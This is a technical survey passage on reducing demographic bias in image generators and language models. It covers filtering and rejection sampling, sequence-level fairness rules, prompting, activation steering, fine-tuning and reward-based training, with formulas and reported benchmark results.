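The thresholded version limits the error instead of the number of queries. After each query, it calculates α, the probability that the images so far could supply a new list drawn from the target. It stops when −ln α falls to the user's tolerance ε, or earlier if it can supply its original list. Suppose the user wants four images and the program has images of three men and one woman. Of the 16 equally likely lists, it can supply the four that contain exactly one woman, so α is 0.25 and −ln α is 1.39. An image of a second woman raises the number of lists it can supply to ten and lowers −ln α to 0.47.

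Jiang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the returned lists and the target is then at most ε, whatever the model's rates, provided it sometimes produces every group. For large batches, they also give the lowest possible cost per output. If δ is the tolerance divided by the number of outputs, the cost is

min over r of max over i (rᵢ / pᵢ), where KL(r‖q) ≤ δ

Here r is the set of shares the program returns. In the running example, accepting 30% women lowers the number of calls per image from 10 to 0.3/0.05, or 6, and gives a KL divergence of 0.082 per image. The thresholded version approaches this minimum as the batch grows.

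In simulations with eight groups, the model's shares ranged from 3% to 20% and the target shares from 9% to 15%. Unfiltered outputs had a KL divergence of 0.19 per output, and matching the target exactly would take about 4.7 calls per output in a large batch. The thresholded and capped versions brought the divergence below 0.05 with about two calls per output. That is a large improvement for one extra call, but 0.05 is not negligible, since with two groups and a 50:50 target it is equivalent to a split of about 34:66.

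### Filtering after prompting

Since a filter can't supply missing groups, Jiang and colleagues combined it with prompts that named a randomly drawn group. They allowed up to 500 calls for each batch of 50 headshots, with 16 equally weighted groups as the target. The KL divergence from the target fell below 0.00015 for all three generators, at an average of 5.1 calls per returned image for Flux-2-dev and about 3.1 for Qwen and HiDream. They drew the images repeatedly from a fixed pool of 1,000 per generator. They also used the same GPT-5.5 labels to select images and to score the result, so labelling errors would not show up in these figures.

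Most of the extra calls for Qwen and HiDream were due to chance variation in small batches, not bias. A batch of 50 contains only about three people from each group on average, but a random list often includes six or seven from one group. Even if a generator matched the target perfectly, the coupon collector would need roughly 2.7 calls per image to fill its list, while returning the first 50 images would already be exact. The extra calls provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prompts working, but a user may reasonably decide to skip them if the generator nearly always draws the person requested.

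Filtering is more useful when prompts often fail, as they did for HiDream's photos of three people. With a limit of 1,000 calls for 50 photos, filtering reduced the divergence to 0.00036 at about 12 calls per returned photo. This figure excludes runs with too few permitted photos to fill the batch, but such runs were extremely unlikely at that limit.

The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of filter. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 invented patients for testing digital health assistants, and the target was an equal number from each quarter of a US index that ranks areas by social vulnerability. When the prompt named the quarter, the patient's ZIP code fell in that quarter about 36% of the time, and nearly all the misses were in more vulnerable areas. Exact filtering took 21.4 calls per patient with this prompt, compared with 1.7 when the prompt named a county and didn't mention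 the index.

### When matching proportions misleads

A simpler filter would choose the batch whose proportions are closest to the target. This is probably what the user wants for a set of illustrations, but it can distort a statistical test. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an audit of how often face recognition software mistakes two people for the same person. They treated every generated headshot as a different person, so every match the software reported was an error.

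Proportion matching fills a batch of 50 with three or four people from each of the 16 groups, which gives 54 pairs of people from the same group. If the 50 people were drawn independently from the target, there would be about 77 such pairs on average, because some groups would by chance contain six or seven people. Pairs from the same group produce most of the errors, so the evenly balanced batch makes the software look better than it is:

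| False-match rate | Flux | Qwen | HiDream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the target | 0.270% | 5.610% | 6.404% |
| Capped coupon collector, 200 calls | 0.257% | 5.295% | 6.099% |
| Proportion matching, 200 calls | 0.205% | 4.089% | 4.670% |

Proportion matching underestimated the error rate by about a quarter for every generator, while the capped coupon collector underestimated it by about 5%.

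The audit also suggested that HiDream's faces within each group were very similar, at least by the software's measure. The software matched 94.7% of HiDream's same-group pairs, compared with 3.7% of Flux's. The coupon collector would not correct this, because it picks at random within each group. The women it returns are as varied and as well drawn as those the model normally produces.

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, measured how much quality can differ between groups after filtering. They used rejection sampling to give diffusion models the right proportions of male and female faces. Precision still differed between the sexes by up to 3.2 percentage points. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, differed by up to 7.7 points. In biographies written by language models, the gaps were up to 25.4 points for precision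 and 15.1 points for recall.

Vérine and colleagues did not try to reach an equal split in the biographies because it would have required too many samples. Some models wrote about women only 16% of the time, and the researchers estimated that balancing them could take more than five times as many samples. The formula for large batches gives a lower figure of about 3.1 calls per biography (0.5/0.16).

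### Enforcing fairness over a sequence

A public image service can't easily hold back a batch until it is balanced, because each user expects an image straight away. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) instead set a deadline for each group. If the deadline is β, the group must appear at least once in every β relevant images. The rule is conditional on a subject, such as "successful business leader", so requests for motorcycles don't count.

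Their algorithm keeps a counter for each group, starting at β:

1. If a request has nothing to do with the subject, or already specifies the attribute, the program passes it on unchanged and leaves the counters alone.
2. If the remaining groups are about to run out of time, the program picks one and adds an instruction to the prompt to show it. For example, it intervenes when three groups each have three images left.
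3. After labelling the image, it resets that group's counter to β and lowers the others by one.

This interferes with few requests and uses only one image call per request, but it guarantees much less than matching a target. In Cheng and colleagues' example with four demographic groups and β = 50, the generator produces 47 Asian business leaders in a row before the program prompts it for a Caucasian, a Latino and an African American person. The sequence meets the definition of fairness even though 94% of the people are Asian.

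Cheng and colleagues prove that the long-run shares of any two groups can differ by at most 1 − k/β, where k is the number of groups. For four groups, this allows a gap of 92 percentage points at β = 50 and 20 points at β = 5. Only β = 4 guarantees equal shares, by forcing the groups to appear in strict rotation. With two groups, β = 20 guarantees at least 5% women, a share the model in the running example already produces on average.

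The algorithm also relies on the generator to follow the added instruction. If the generator draws someone who doesn't match it, the program still returns the image and may miss the deadline. The coupon collector would discard the image and try again, so it works even with an unreliable generator, as long as the labels are right.

In tests without enforcement, how long a group went without appearing depended strongly on the subject. With DALL-E 3, both genders appeared within about five images of successful business leaders, but this took 13 to 20 images for poor people because women appeared less often. GLM-4, a Chinese system, drew almost only white people when asked for an overweight person. The only evidence that enforcement fixed this is a single row of visibly more varied images, without measurements of each group's share.

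Related methods control the running balance more tightly, but they were designed for sequences of decisions, such as those of a classifier. *Fairness Shields* (2024) overrides decisions when necessary to keep a fairness measure within a set limit in every run of a fixed length. Over repeated periods, the guarantee holds only if members of each group appear often enough. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) intervenes at random, and more strongly the more unfair past decisions have been. This keeps the measure within a tolerated range with high probability and brings it into a desired range in the long run. Neither guarantee fixes the distribution of whole batches, which the face-recognition audit needed.

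## What works for language models?

A user who wants balanced portraits can count the faces and correct the proportions, but text needs other tools because a single answer can be unfair. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, give the example of an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair. Asked who was productive, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the jogger. Choosing the wheelchair user half the time would balance the answers, but each one would still be a guess. The right response is that there isn't enough information in the description to tell who was productive.

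In other tasks the harm is unequal treatment. A model that screens job applications is unfair if changing only the applicant's name changes its decision. Proportions still matter for some text, such as the pronouns used for animals in stories, but most researchers working on language models try to remove unfounded assumptions or to make decisions the same for every group.

### Instructions, reasoning and revision

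The cheapest remedy is to ask the model to be fair. Xu and colleagues tested four ways of doing so:

- Self-Awareness adds one line to the question, warning the model about a bias such as age bias.
- Chain of thought tells the model to think step by step about how to avoid the bias before it answers.
- Self-Reflection lets the model answer, then tells it to recheck the answer, remove any bias and answer again.
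- Self-Help has the model rewrite the prompt so that it won't invite a biased answer, then submits the new prompt in a fresh session.

Some methods need much more computation than others. On one set of 15,678 short questions, Llama-3.1-8B processed 1.2 million tokens with the one-line warning, 1.6 million with Self-Reflection, 2.2 million with chain of thought and 6.9 million with Self-Help. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), having a model revise its answer doubled the waiting time, from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2 to about 14.6 seconds on Llama-3.3-70B.

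Instructions against bias that work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview job applicants, and varied the applicants' names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and in simple prompts the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. This happened with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as with open models, and the differences consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

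The models justified their biased decisions with neutral-sounding explanations that never mentioned race or gender, so reading their reasoning didn't help to catch the bias. Asking for reasoning may improve an answer, but the reasoning is poor evidence that the answer is fair.

### Reweighting the next word

A user who can read a model's next-word probabilities can change them directly. The best-known method of this kind comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. It runs the model twice on the same text x. The second time, it puts a sentence in front that invites bias, such as a statement that the following text discriminates against people because of their gender. For each possible next word w, it calculates

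Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the biased introduction)

A negative Δ means that the invitation made the word more likely. The method then multiplies the word's ordinary probability by a factor α and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p_new(w | x) ∝ α(w) · p(w | x)

α(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and e^(λ·Δ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The decay constant λ sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.14 after the invitation. Then Δ is −0.04, and with λ = 50 the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.135. The word's probability falls to about 0.0135 before rescaling. If no other word is penalized, rescaling raises it to 0.0148.

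The penalty depends on the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio, so it hardly affects rare words. If a word's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the word has become four times as likely, but the penalty removes only 14% of its probability.

Schick and colleagues ask the model for biased text in order to avoid it. They chose this indirect design because language models of the time handled negation badly, as image generators do. They also point out that a text introduced as "not racist" is probably one that somebody could mistake for racist, so asking for "not racist" text would change the topic.

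They tested the method on GPT2-XL with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier measured six properties, including threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity:

| GPT2-XL | Average rate of the six properties | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
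| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | – |
| Further training on 10,000 non-toxic documents | 32.8% | 18.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The strongest setting raised perplexity noticeably, but human raters found its text slightly more fluent and coherent than the original. They also found the six properties half as often as in the original, which supports the classifier's result even though the classifier had flagged far more text than they did.

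Self-debiasing reduced stereotyping less than it reduced toxicity. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped, RoBERTa rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely 65.5% of the time. Self-debiasing reduced this to 58.8%, where 50% would be neutral. For sexual orientation, the bias increased in all three models tested. Schick and colleagues suggest this is because both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, for example when one insults gay men and the other straight men, so the method penalises both.

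### Adding or removing a direction

Activation steering works much as it does in image generators. Researchers use contrasting inputs to find a direction w, of length 1, for an attribute or a bias, and then edit each activation h in one of three ways:

- Adding the direction: h_new = h + c·w
- Removing it: h_new = h − (h·w)w
- Moving to a midpoint: h_new = h − (h·w − b)w

The strength c can be positive or negative, and b is halfway between two groups' average positions along w. Suppose those averages are 2 and 6, and a new activation lies at 5. Removal would move it to 0, outside the normal range for either group, while the third method would move it to the midpoint, 4. That may be why Karvonen and Marks found that removal left some models unable to give valid answers. They used the third method instead, after scaling the directions to account for how much the activations vary.

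Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, tested the additive method on Mistral-7B. They calculated a vector for each of eight kinds of bias from 300 pairs of answers, and compared steering with three alternatives. One was a plain instruction to be fair. Another, a self-check, had the model write several answers and return the first that it classified as free of bias. The third was LoRA fine-tuning on the same data as the vectors. The table averages their results over the kinds of bias in each test:

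| Mistral-7B (higher is better) | Untreated | Instruction | Self-check | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, non-stereotyped answers | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet, combined score | 70.6 | 67.3 | – | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. CLEAR-Bias adds tricks meant to provoke a biased answer. Steering did best on both and did the least damage to general knowledge. Fine-tuning was clearly better on StereoSet, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites.

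The fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. It has therefore lost nearly all the ability the test measures. Siddique and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on BBQ. Fine-tuning doesn't have to do this much harm, so the result is weak evidence against training in general.

Karvonen and Marks provide stronger evidence for editing activations, because they found their race and gender directions in a separate, artificial dataset and then tested the edit on realistic hiring prompts. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the résumé's only racial cue was membership of an alumni network from a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3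 models. However, users can't make such edits to closed commercial models.

### Prompting against training

*BiasFreeBench*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the broadest comparison of the two approaches here. It sets the four prompting methods described above against four that change the weights:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give anti-stereotypical responses, for example to describe a physicist as a young woman.
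- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the anti-stereotypical one.
- Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses both scores to train the language model.
- Task Vector first fine-tunes a copy of the model to be biased. It then subtracts the change in weights from the original: θ_new = θ − (θ_biased − θ).

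SFT, DPO and Task Vector used 8,497 StereoSet examples for training. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They could only prompt GPT-4o-mini, and Safe RLHF didn't support the reasoning models.

The first test used BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, like the one about the office. The second, FairMT-Bench, has 10,195 conversations of five turns, and the researchers scored only the model's last reply. The Bias-Free Score for BBQ is

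(N_anti + N_unknown) / (N_stereo + N_anti + N_unknown)

N_stereo and N_anti count the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices. N_unknown counts responses such as "not enough information", "both" or a refusal. For conversations, the score is the share of replies that a majority of three automatic judges considered unbiased, again including refusals. Three of the models show the main patterns:

| Bias-Free Score (%) | BBQ: Llama-3.1 | BBQ: Qwen2.5 | BBQ: Qwen3 | Conversations: Llama-3.1 | Conversations: Qwen2.5 | Conversations: Qwen3 |
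|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.4 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 79.9 |
| Self-Awareness | 52.6 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Self-Reflection | 82.7 | 58.4 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 96.9 |
| Self-Help | 95.5 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 82.6 |
| Chain of thought | 82.8 | 87.2 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| SFT | 52.1 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 82.1 | 65.7 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 82.5 | 59.6 | 83.3 |
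| Task Vector | 82.8 | 64.6 | 47.3 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 38.8 | – | 88.7 | 44.4 | – |

Chain of thought scored highest for all seven models in conversations and for five of the seven on BBQ. A training method scored highest only once, when Task Vector raised DeepSeek-LLM's BBQ score from 53.9 to 93.9. Safe RLHF often made scores worse, perhaps because its reward for helpfulness discourages models from saying they don't know.

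The comparison wasn't entirely even. On BBQ, the prompts named the kind of bias that each question tested, while the trained models had to apply what they had learned from pairs of sentences to a different task. One reviewer suspected that limited computing time had left the trained models undertrained. Xu and colleagues replied that all the training runs had converged, but that they only had the resources for a small official subset of the Safe RLHF data. The results therefore favour prompting over these particular training runs, and a developer with better data might get much better results from training.

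Model size seems to matter more for prompting than for training. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the average score rose with size for prompting but stayed roughly level for training. The reviewer objected that the methods varied too much to show a clear trend. Earlier work by Schick and colleagues makes the trend plausible. A model needs to recognise bias before it can follow an instruction to avoid it, and they found that the smallest GPT-2 model recognised toxic text no better than chance, while GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time.

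Training on one kind of bias sometimes helped with others. StereoSet covers race, gender, profession and religion, whereas BBQ also includes subjects such as age and disability. DPO trained only on gender did about as well as DPO trained on all four StereoSet subjects, but SFT generalised best when trained on all four. These gains appeared mostly on Llama-3.1; on Qwen2.5, almost every version of SFT and DPO lowered the score.

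### Fairer choices or fewer choices?

The same reviewer's most serious objection was that the Bias-Free Score rewards evasion. A model that never answered a question about people would score 100%. Using the published rates for Llama-3.1 on BBQ, one can separate how often the model declined to choose from how stereotyped its choices were:

| Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ | Bias-Free Score | Declined to choose | Stereotyped share of choices made |
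|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.4% | 24.6% | 63% |
| Self-Reflection | 82.7% | 66.2% | 51% |
| Self-Help | 95.5% | 93.2% | 65% |
| Chain of thought | 82.8% | 70.3% | 58% |
| SFT | 52.1% | 12.8% | 55% |
| Task Vector | 82.8% | 72.4% | 62% |

Self-Help, the top scorer, improved the model almost entirely by making it decline to choose. When the model did choose, its choices were as stereotyped as before. SFT made the model's choices more balanced but also made it choose more often. The score does not show this difference between the methods.

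Declining is the correct response to these questions, so the high scores reflect a real improvement. However, the prompts told the model to choose one of the two people. When Xu and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, untreated Qwen2.5's score rose from 44.3% to 94.9%, and chain of thought added less than 3 points to that. Most of this model's apparent bias came from being forced to choose. Llama-3.1's score rose only to 71.0%, and chain of thought still added 16 points.

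*BiasFreeBench* leaves out questions whose answer is in the text, so it can't show whether a method makes the model decline those too. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, tested this for activation steering. BBQ's own bias score for ambiguous questions is equivalent to

s = c · (2d − 1)

Here c is the share of questions for which the model chooses a person, and d is the stereotyped share of those choices. The score moves towards zero if the choices become more balanced or if the model makes fewer of them. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on questions about religion, the score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072. But the model chose a person far less often, with c falling from 0.845 to 0.485, and these figures imply that d rose slightly, from about 54% to 57%.

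Steering lowered this score in all 11 of BBQ's categories. On questions that contained the answer, a separate score for stereotyped choices fell in only eight categories. In a sample of 1,500 such questions from six categories, steering changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown", which is always wrong for these questions.

Whether steering makes a model answer less often depends on the model. Steering Llama-3.2-3B reduced stereotyped choices in all six categories tested and hardly changed how often it answered. Answering less often explained more than half of the change in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model and settings. Anyone who uses steering therefore has to measure the answer rate for their own model.

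Li and colleagues also developed a better steering direction for Qwen2.5-7B. They calculated how small changes in the activations would affect each answer's score, then chose a direction meant to shift the preference between the two people without affecting "unknown". It changed the answer rate one-fourteenth as much as ordinary steering did, and the preference four times as much. Similar directions without the protection for "unknown" did about as well, so that protection doesn't explain the improvement. Compared with the standard steering methods, a one-line instruction produced the largest real reduction in stereotyped preference on questions about age.

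The hiring results avoid this problem because the models had to give a yes-or-no decision. In settings where the models were already fair, Karvonen and Marks's edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%.

### Longer conversations and open-ended writing

Methods that work on short questions don't always work on longer text. Self-Help raised BBQ scores by up to 45 percentage points, but conversation scores by at most 14, and it lowered the score of one reasoning model. Rewriting a whole conversation is harder than rewriting one question, and 3.8% of the replies no longer matched what the user had asked. The one-line warning did much better in conversations than on BBQ, and usually came second to chain of thought.

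Some of that success depended on the choice of judges. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini as one of the judges, the warning's gain on Llama-3.1 shrank from 12 points to 6, which was no better than Task Vector's gain. Chain of thought remained the best method, at 82.0% compared with 69.0% for the untreated model.

*BiasFilter* (2025) adapts filtering to long replies. It keeps several unfinished versions of a reply, scores them for fairness at regular intervals with a separately trained reward model, and continues with the better ones. It reduced bias about age, gender, race and religion in seven open models and two closed ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and outperformed six other methods. This is encouraging for open-ended text, but like any filter, the method can only choose from text the model generates.

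Creative writing is the least certain case. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) warns that existing methods depend heavily on the setting and may stop working when the prompts change. A judge that labels each reply as biased or unbiased would also miss patterns that appear only across many stories, such as more attention to girls' appearance or a shortage of female animals.

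As with images, a running record of earlier outputs might help with such patterns. In *B-Score*, models asked to make a random choice gave less skewed answers when they could see their previous answers to the same question.

### Side effects

Xu and colleagues checked the trained models' general abilities with tests of reading, reasoning and truthfulness. SFT and DPO changed accuracy in reading and reasoning by no more than 2 percentage points. Task Vector, which had done best of the four training methods on BBQ, seriously damaged general abilities. It reduced Llama-3.1's accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, from 94% to 60%.

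They didn't run these checks on the prompting methods, but Siddique and colleagues did, and their fairness instruction cut Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy from 50.7% to 34.4%. An operator can at least leave the instruction out when a question has nothing to do with people. *FairSteer* (2025) makes a similar choice automatically for steering, editing the activations only when a classifier detects signs of bias in them.

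Reducing one bias can also increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race. All four methods could make a model more biased outside the targeted category, or less coherent. Larger models lost less coherence. The paper calls all four methods post-hoc, but one of them, BiasEdit, changes the weights, so these problems can occur whether or not a method changes the weights.

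A model can also learn to ignore differences that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a US clothing store that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which item the store may refuse to let an applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion, so the correct answer is the cap. A model that treats both items alike gets this wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that prompting models to avoid bias can make such mistakes more common. Most fairness benchmarks wouldn't reveal these mistakes, since 32 of the 37 they reviewed reward treating every group the same.

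*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups, but default to treating groups equally when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. The paper splits these tasks into two prompts, which improves the answers, though some models then treat the groups as identical in response to the first.

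## How does debiasing during training work?

In-training debiasing aims to make a generator produce a balanced set of images from an ordinary prompt and ordinary random noise. Researchers first trained new generators with corrected objectives or data. As training from scratch became too expensive, they began adjusting pretrained generators instead, often changing only a small part of the model.

### Training a new generator

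*FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), one of the earliest methods, generated artificial records rather than images, for training classifiers. Each record contains some personal attributes x, a decision y such as whether to hire someone, and a protected attribute s such as sex. An ordinary GAN would reproduce any discrimination in the real records. Assigning s at random would hide the discrimination without removing it, because the other attributes can still reveal a person's real sex.

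FairGAN therefore has two discriminators. D₁ tries to tell real records from artificial ones, and D₂ tries to work out s from x and y. Training pushes the generator G to fool both:

min over G, max over D₁ and D₂: V₁(G, D₁) + λ · V₂(G, D₂)

V₁ and V₂ measure how well the discriminators do, and λ sets the importance of fairness relative to realism. If D₂ does no better than chance, a classifier trained on the artificial records can't learn to treat the groups differently. However, the generator keeps each group's original share, so if 30% of the real records belong to women, 30% of the artificial ones will too. The generator also removes differences between groups that may be relevant, such as a real difference in working hours.

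Choi and colleagues, who introduced the fairness discrepancy, change the proportions instead. They assume that a developer has a large biased collection of photographs and a smaller balanced one, neither with labels for the sensitive attribute. Each photograph x in the biased collection receives a weight:

w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x) = γ · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Here p_ref and p_bias are the probability densities of the photograph in the balanced and biased collections. Nobody knows these densities, so a classifier estimates c(x), the probability that the photograph came from the balanced collection. The factor γ is the size of the biased collection divided by the size of the balanced one. Training multiplies each photograph's contribution to the loss by its weight.

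Suppose both collections contain 100 photographs, so γ = 1, and women make up 90 of the biased set and 50 of the balanced one. Of the 60 photographs of men, 50 come from the balanced set, so c = 50/60 and w = 5. For women, c = 50/140 and w = 0.56. The ten men in the biased set then have a total weight of 50, the same as the 90 women. The classifier is trained only to predict which collection a photograph came from, so nobody has to specify that the collections differ in gender balance.

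Choi and colleagues tested this 90:10 mix on celebrity faces. In a sample of 100 generated faces, an attribute classifier labelled 52 as women and 48 as men. Across four sizes of balanced collection, the weights reduced the fairness discrepancy by an average of 49% compared with treating all photographs equally. Training on the balanced collection alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased photographs were still useful.

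Unlike a filter, which can only select from faces a generator already produces, this method can use the added photographs to teach the generator new ones. But it relies heavily on a few photographs of men, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces variety within the rarer group. Image quality also fell slightly.

### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, start from a finished Stable Diffusion 1.5. *LightFair* describes their method as fine-tuning on balanced data, but the images it learns from are the model's own. For gender, each update works as follows:

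1. Generate 24 images from one prompt and use a classifier to estimate the gender of each face.
2. Draw 24 labels at random from the target distribution and match them to the images in the way that requires the least change.
3. Average the result over all possible draws, which gives each image a probability of needing the label "woman" or "man".
4. Give the image its more likely label as a target if that probability is at least 0.8. Otherwise, give it no target.
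5. Adjust the weights to make the target labels more probable.

Suppose the batch contains 20 men and four women, and the target is an equal split. The program ranks the images by how female the faces look to the classifier. The tenth image receives the label "woman" in 85% of draws, but the eleventh in only 73%. The top ten images therefore get the target "woman", the bottom ten get "man", and the middle four get no target. Six of the top ten images show men and have to change to show women. Leaving the middle four without a target allows for chance, since even a fair generator would seldom produce exactly 12 of each.

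The loss for this part is

L_align = −(1/N) · Σ log h(yᵢ | xᵢ)

N is the number of images, h(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the classifier's probability for the target label yᵢ of image xᵢ, and the sum covers only images with a target. The full loss adds two penalties:

L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

L_img compares each image with the one the original model makes from the same noise, and L_face penalises faces that don't resemble any in a collection of real photographs. In the gender experiment, the weight on L_img, λ_img, is 8 for images that already have the right label and 0.32 for a face that has to change. The higher weight discourages the model from altering images unnecessarily.

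The updates are difficult to calculate because each image results from about 20 successive calls to the same network. When Shen and colleagues traced the loss back through the whole chain, the gradients became so large and erratic that the loss had not fallen after 1,000 updates. They solved this by treating the input to each step as fixed and giving every step equal weight:

dz₀/dθ ≈ −Σₜ ∂εₜ/∂θ

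Here z₀ is the finished image in latent space, θ stands for the weights, and εₜ is the noise the network predicts at step t.

The main experiments apply LoRA to the text encoder and leave the noise-predicting network alone. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations, which took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and tested the model on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference between the shares of any two groups. Its maximum is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations:

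| Training target | Gender bias | Race bias | Combined bias | Similarity to original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

A gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 83:17, and 0.16 means about 58:42. With 60 images per occupation, even an unbiased generator would score about 0.10 by chance, so training on both attributes came close to the best measurable result. Training on race alone made the gender imbalance slightly worse.

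Fine-tuning can train a generator to use its starting noise to choose attributes such as gender evenly, without a separate random draw. The size of the correction can also vary with the prompt. In the model trained on both attributes, the gender score for electrical repairers fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while cardiologists, whom the original model had split evenly, stayed close to even at 0.10. A fixed offset like *DebFilter*'s would have made the split for cardiologists uneven.

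The correction also worked on pictures of two people, where the gender score for all faces fell from 0.43 to 0.18 and the race score from 0.45 to 0.15. It was weaker on 40 captions from a web dataset (such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting."), where the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

Much of this debiasing may not require changing the model's weights. Shen and colleagues also used their loss to train five artificial tokens placed before the prompt, keeping everything else frozen. This post-hoc version reduced the gender score to 0.24, almost the same as tuning the text encoder. For gender, the training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether the weights change.

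Tuning the noise-predicting network achieved a similar score of 0.22 but damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author perceived as the other. The network had apparently learned details that influence the classifier more than they influence people, so Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the prompt or text encoder first.

Tuning the text encoder also has side effects. On 19 prompts written by ordinary users, the lead author noticed an unnatural face, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg, though the sample was small and the judgments subjective. A clearer side effect is that debiasing for gender and race reduced the share of older people across the test occupations from 20% to 15%, although age was not a target.

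When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% older people, the resulting share was 24.8%, and the gender and race scores stayed just as good. They set the age target within each gender and racial group because the model could otherwise have met its separate targets by making the white women young and the Black men old.

### Giving each image a reward

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each output. Unlike Shen and colleagues' loss, this doesn't require gradients from the classifier. The difficulty is that balance is a property of a group, so no single image can be balanced. Their method, Fair-GRPO, scores each image by how rare its category is among 20 images from the same prompt. If Nₖ of the N images belong to category k, the basic reward is

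r(k) = log((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ)

A tiny constant prevents division by zero. For attributes with more than two categories, the program subtracts the average of the categories' rewards, so perfect balance gives a reward of zero. It also limits every reward to between −5 and 5.

Suppose the 20 images show 15 women and five men. Each image of a woman gets a reward of log(5/15), or −1.10, and each image of a man gets +1.10. If 16 of the people are young, three are middle-aged and one is elderly, the rewards for age are −2.48, +0.64 and +1.85. The program adds the rewards for different attributes, so an image of a young woman gets −3.58 and an image of an elderly man gets +2.95, before counting race.

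Training then makes the denoising steps behind the higher-scoring images more likely. If men later become the majority, images of men get a negative reward, which should prevent overcorrection as long as the labels are right. For an unequal target, N − Nₖ can be replaced with the number of images the category should have. A second term in the loss penalises the model for moving too far from the original.

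Fair-GRPO counts what the model produces during training, but the finished model can generate each image without a record of the others. A program like DebiasPI must keep counting for as long as it generates images.

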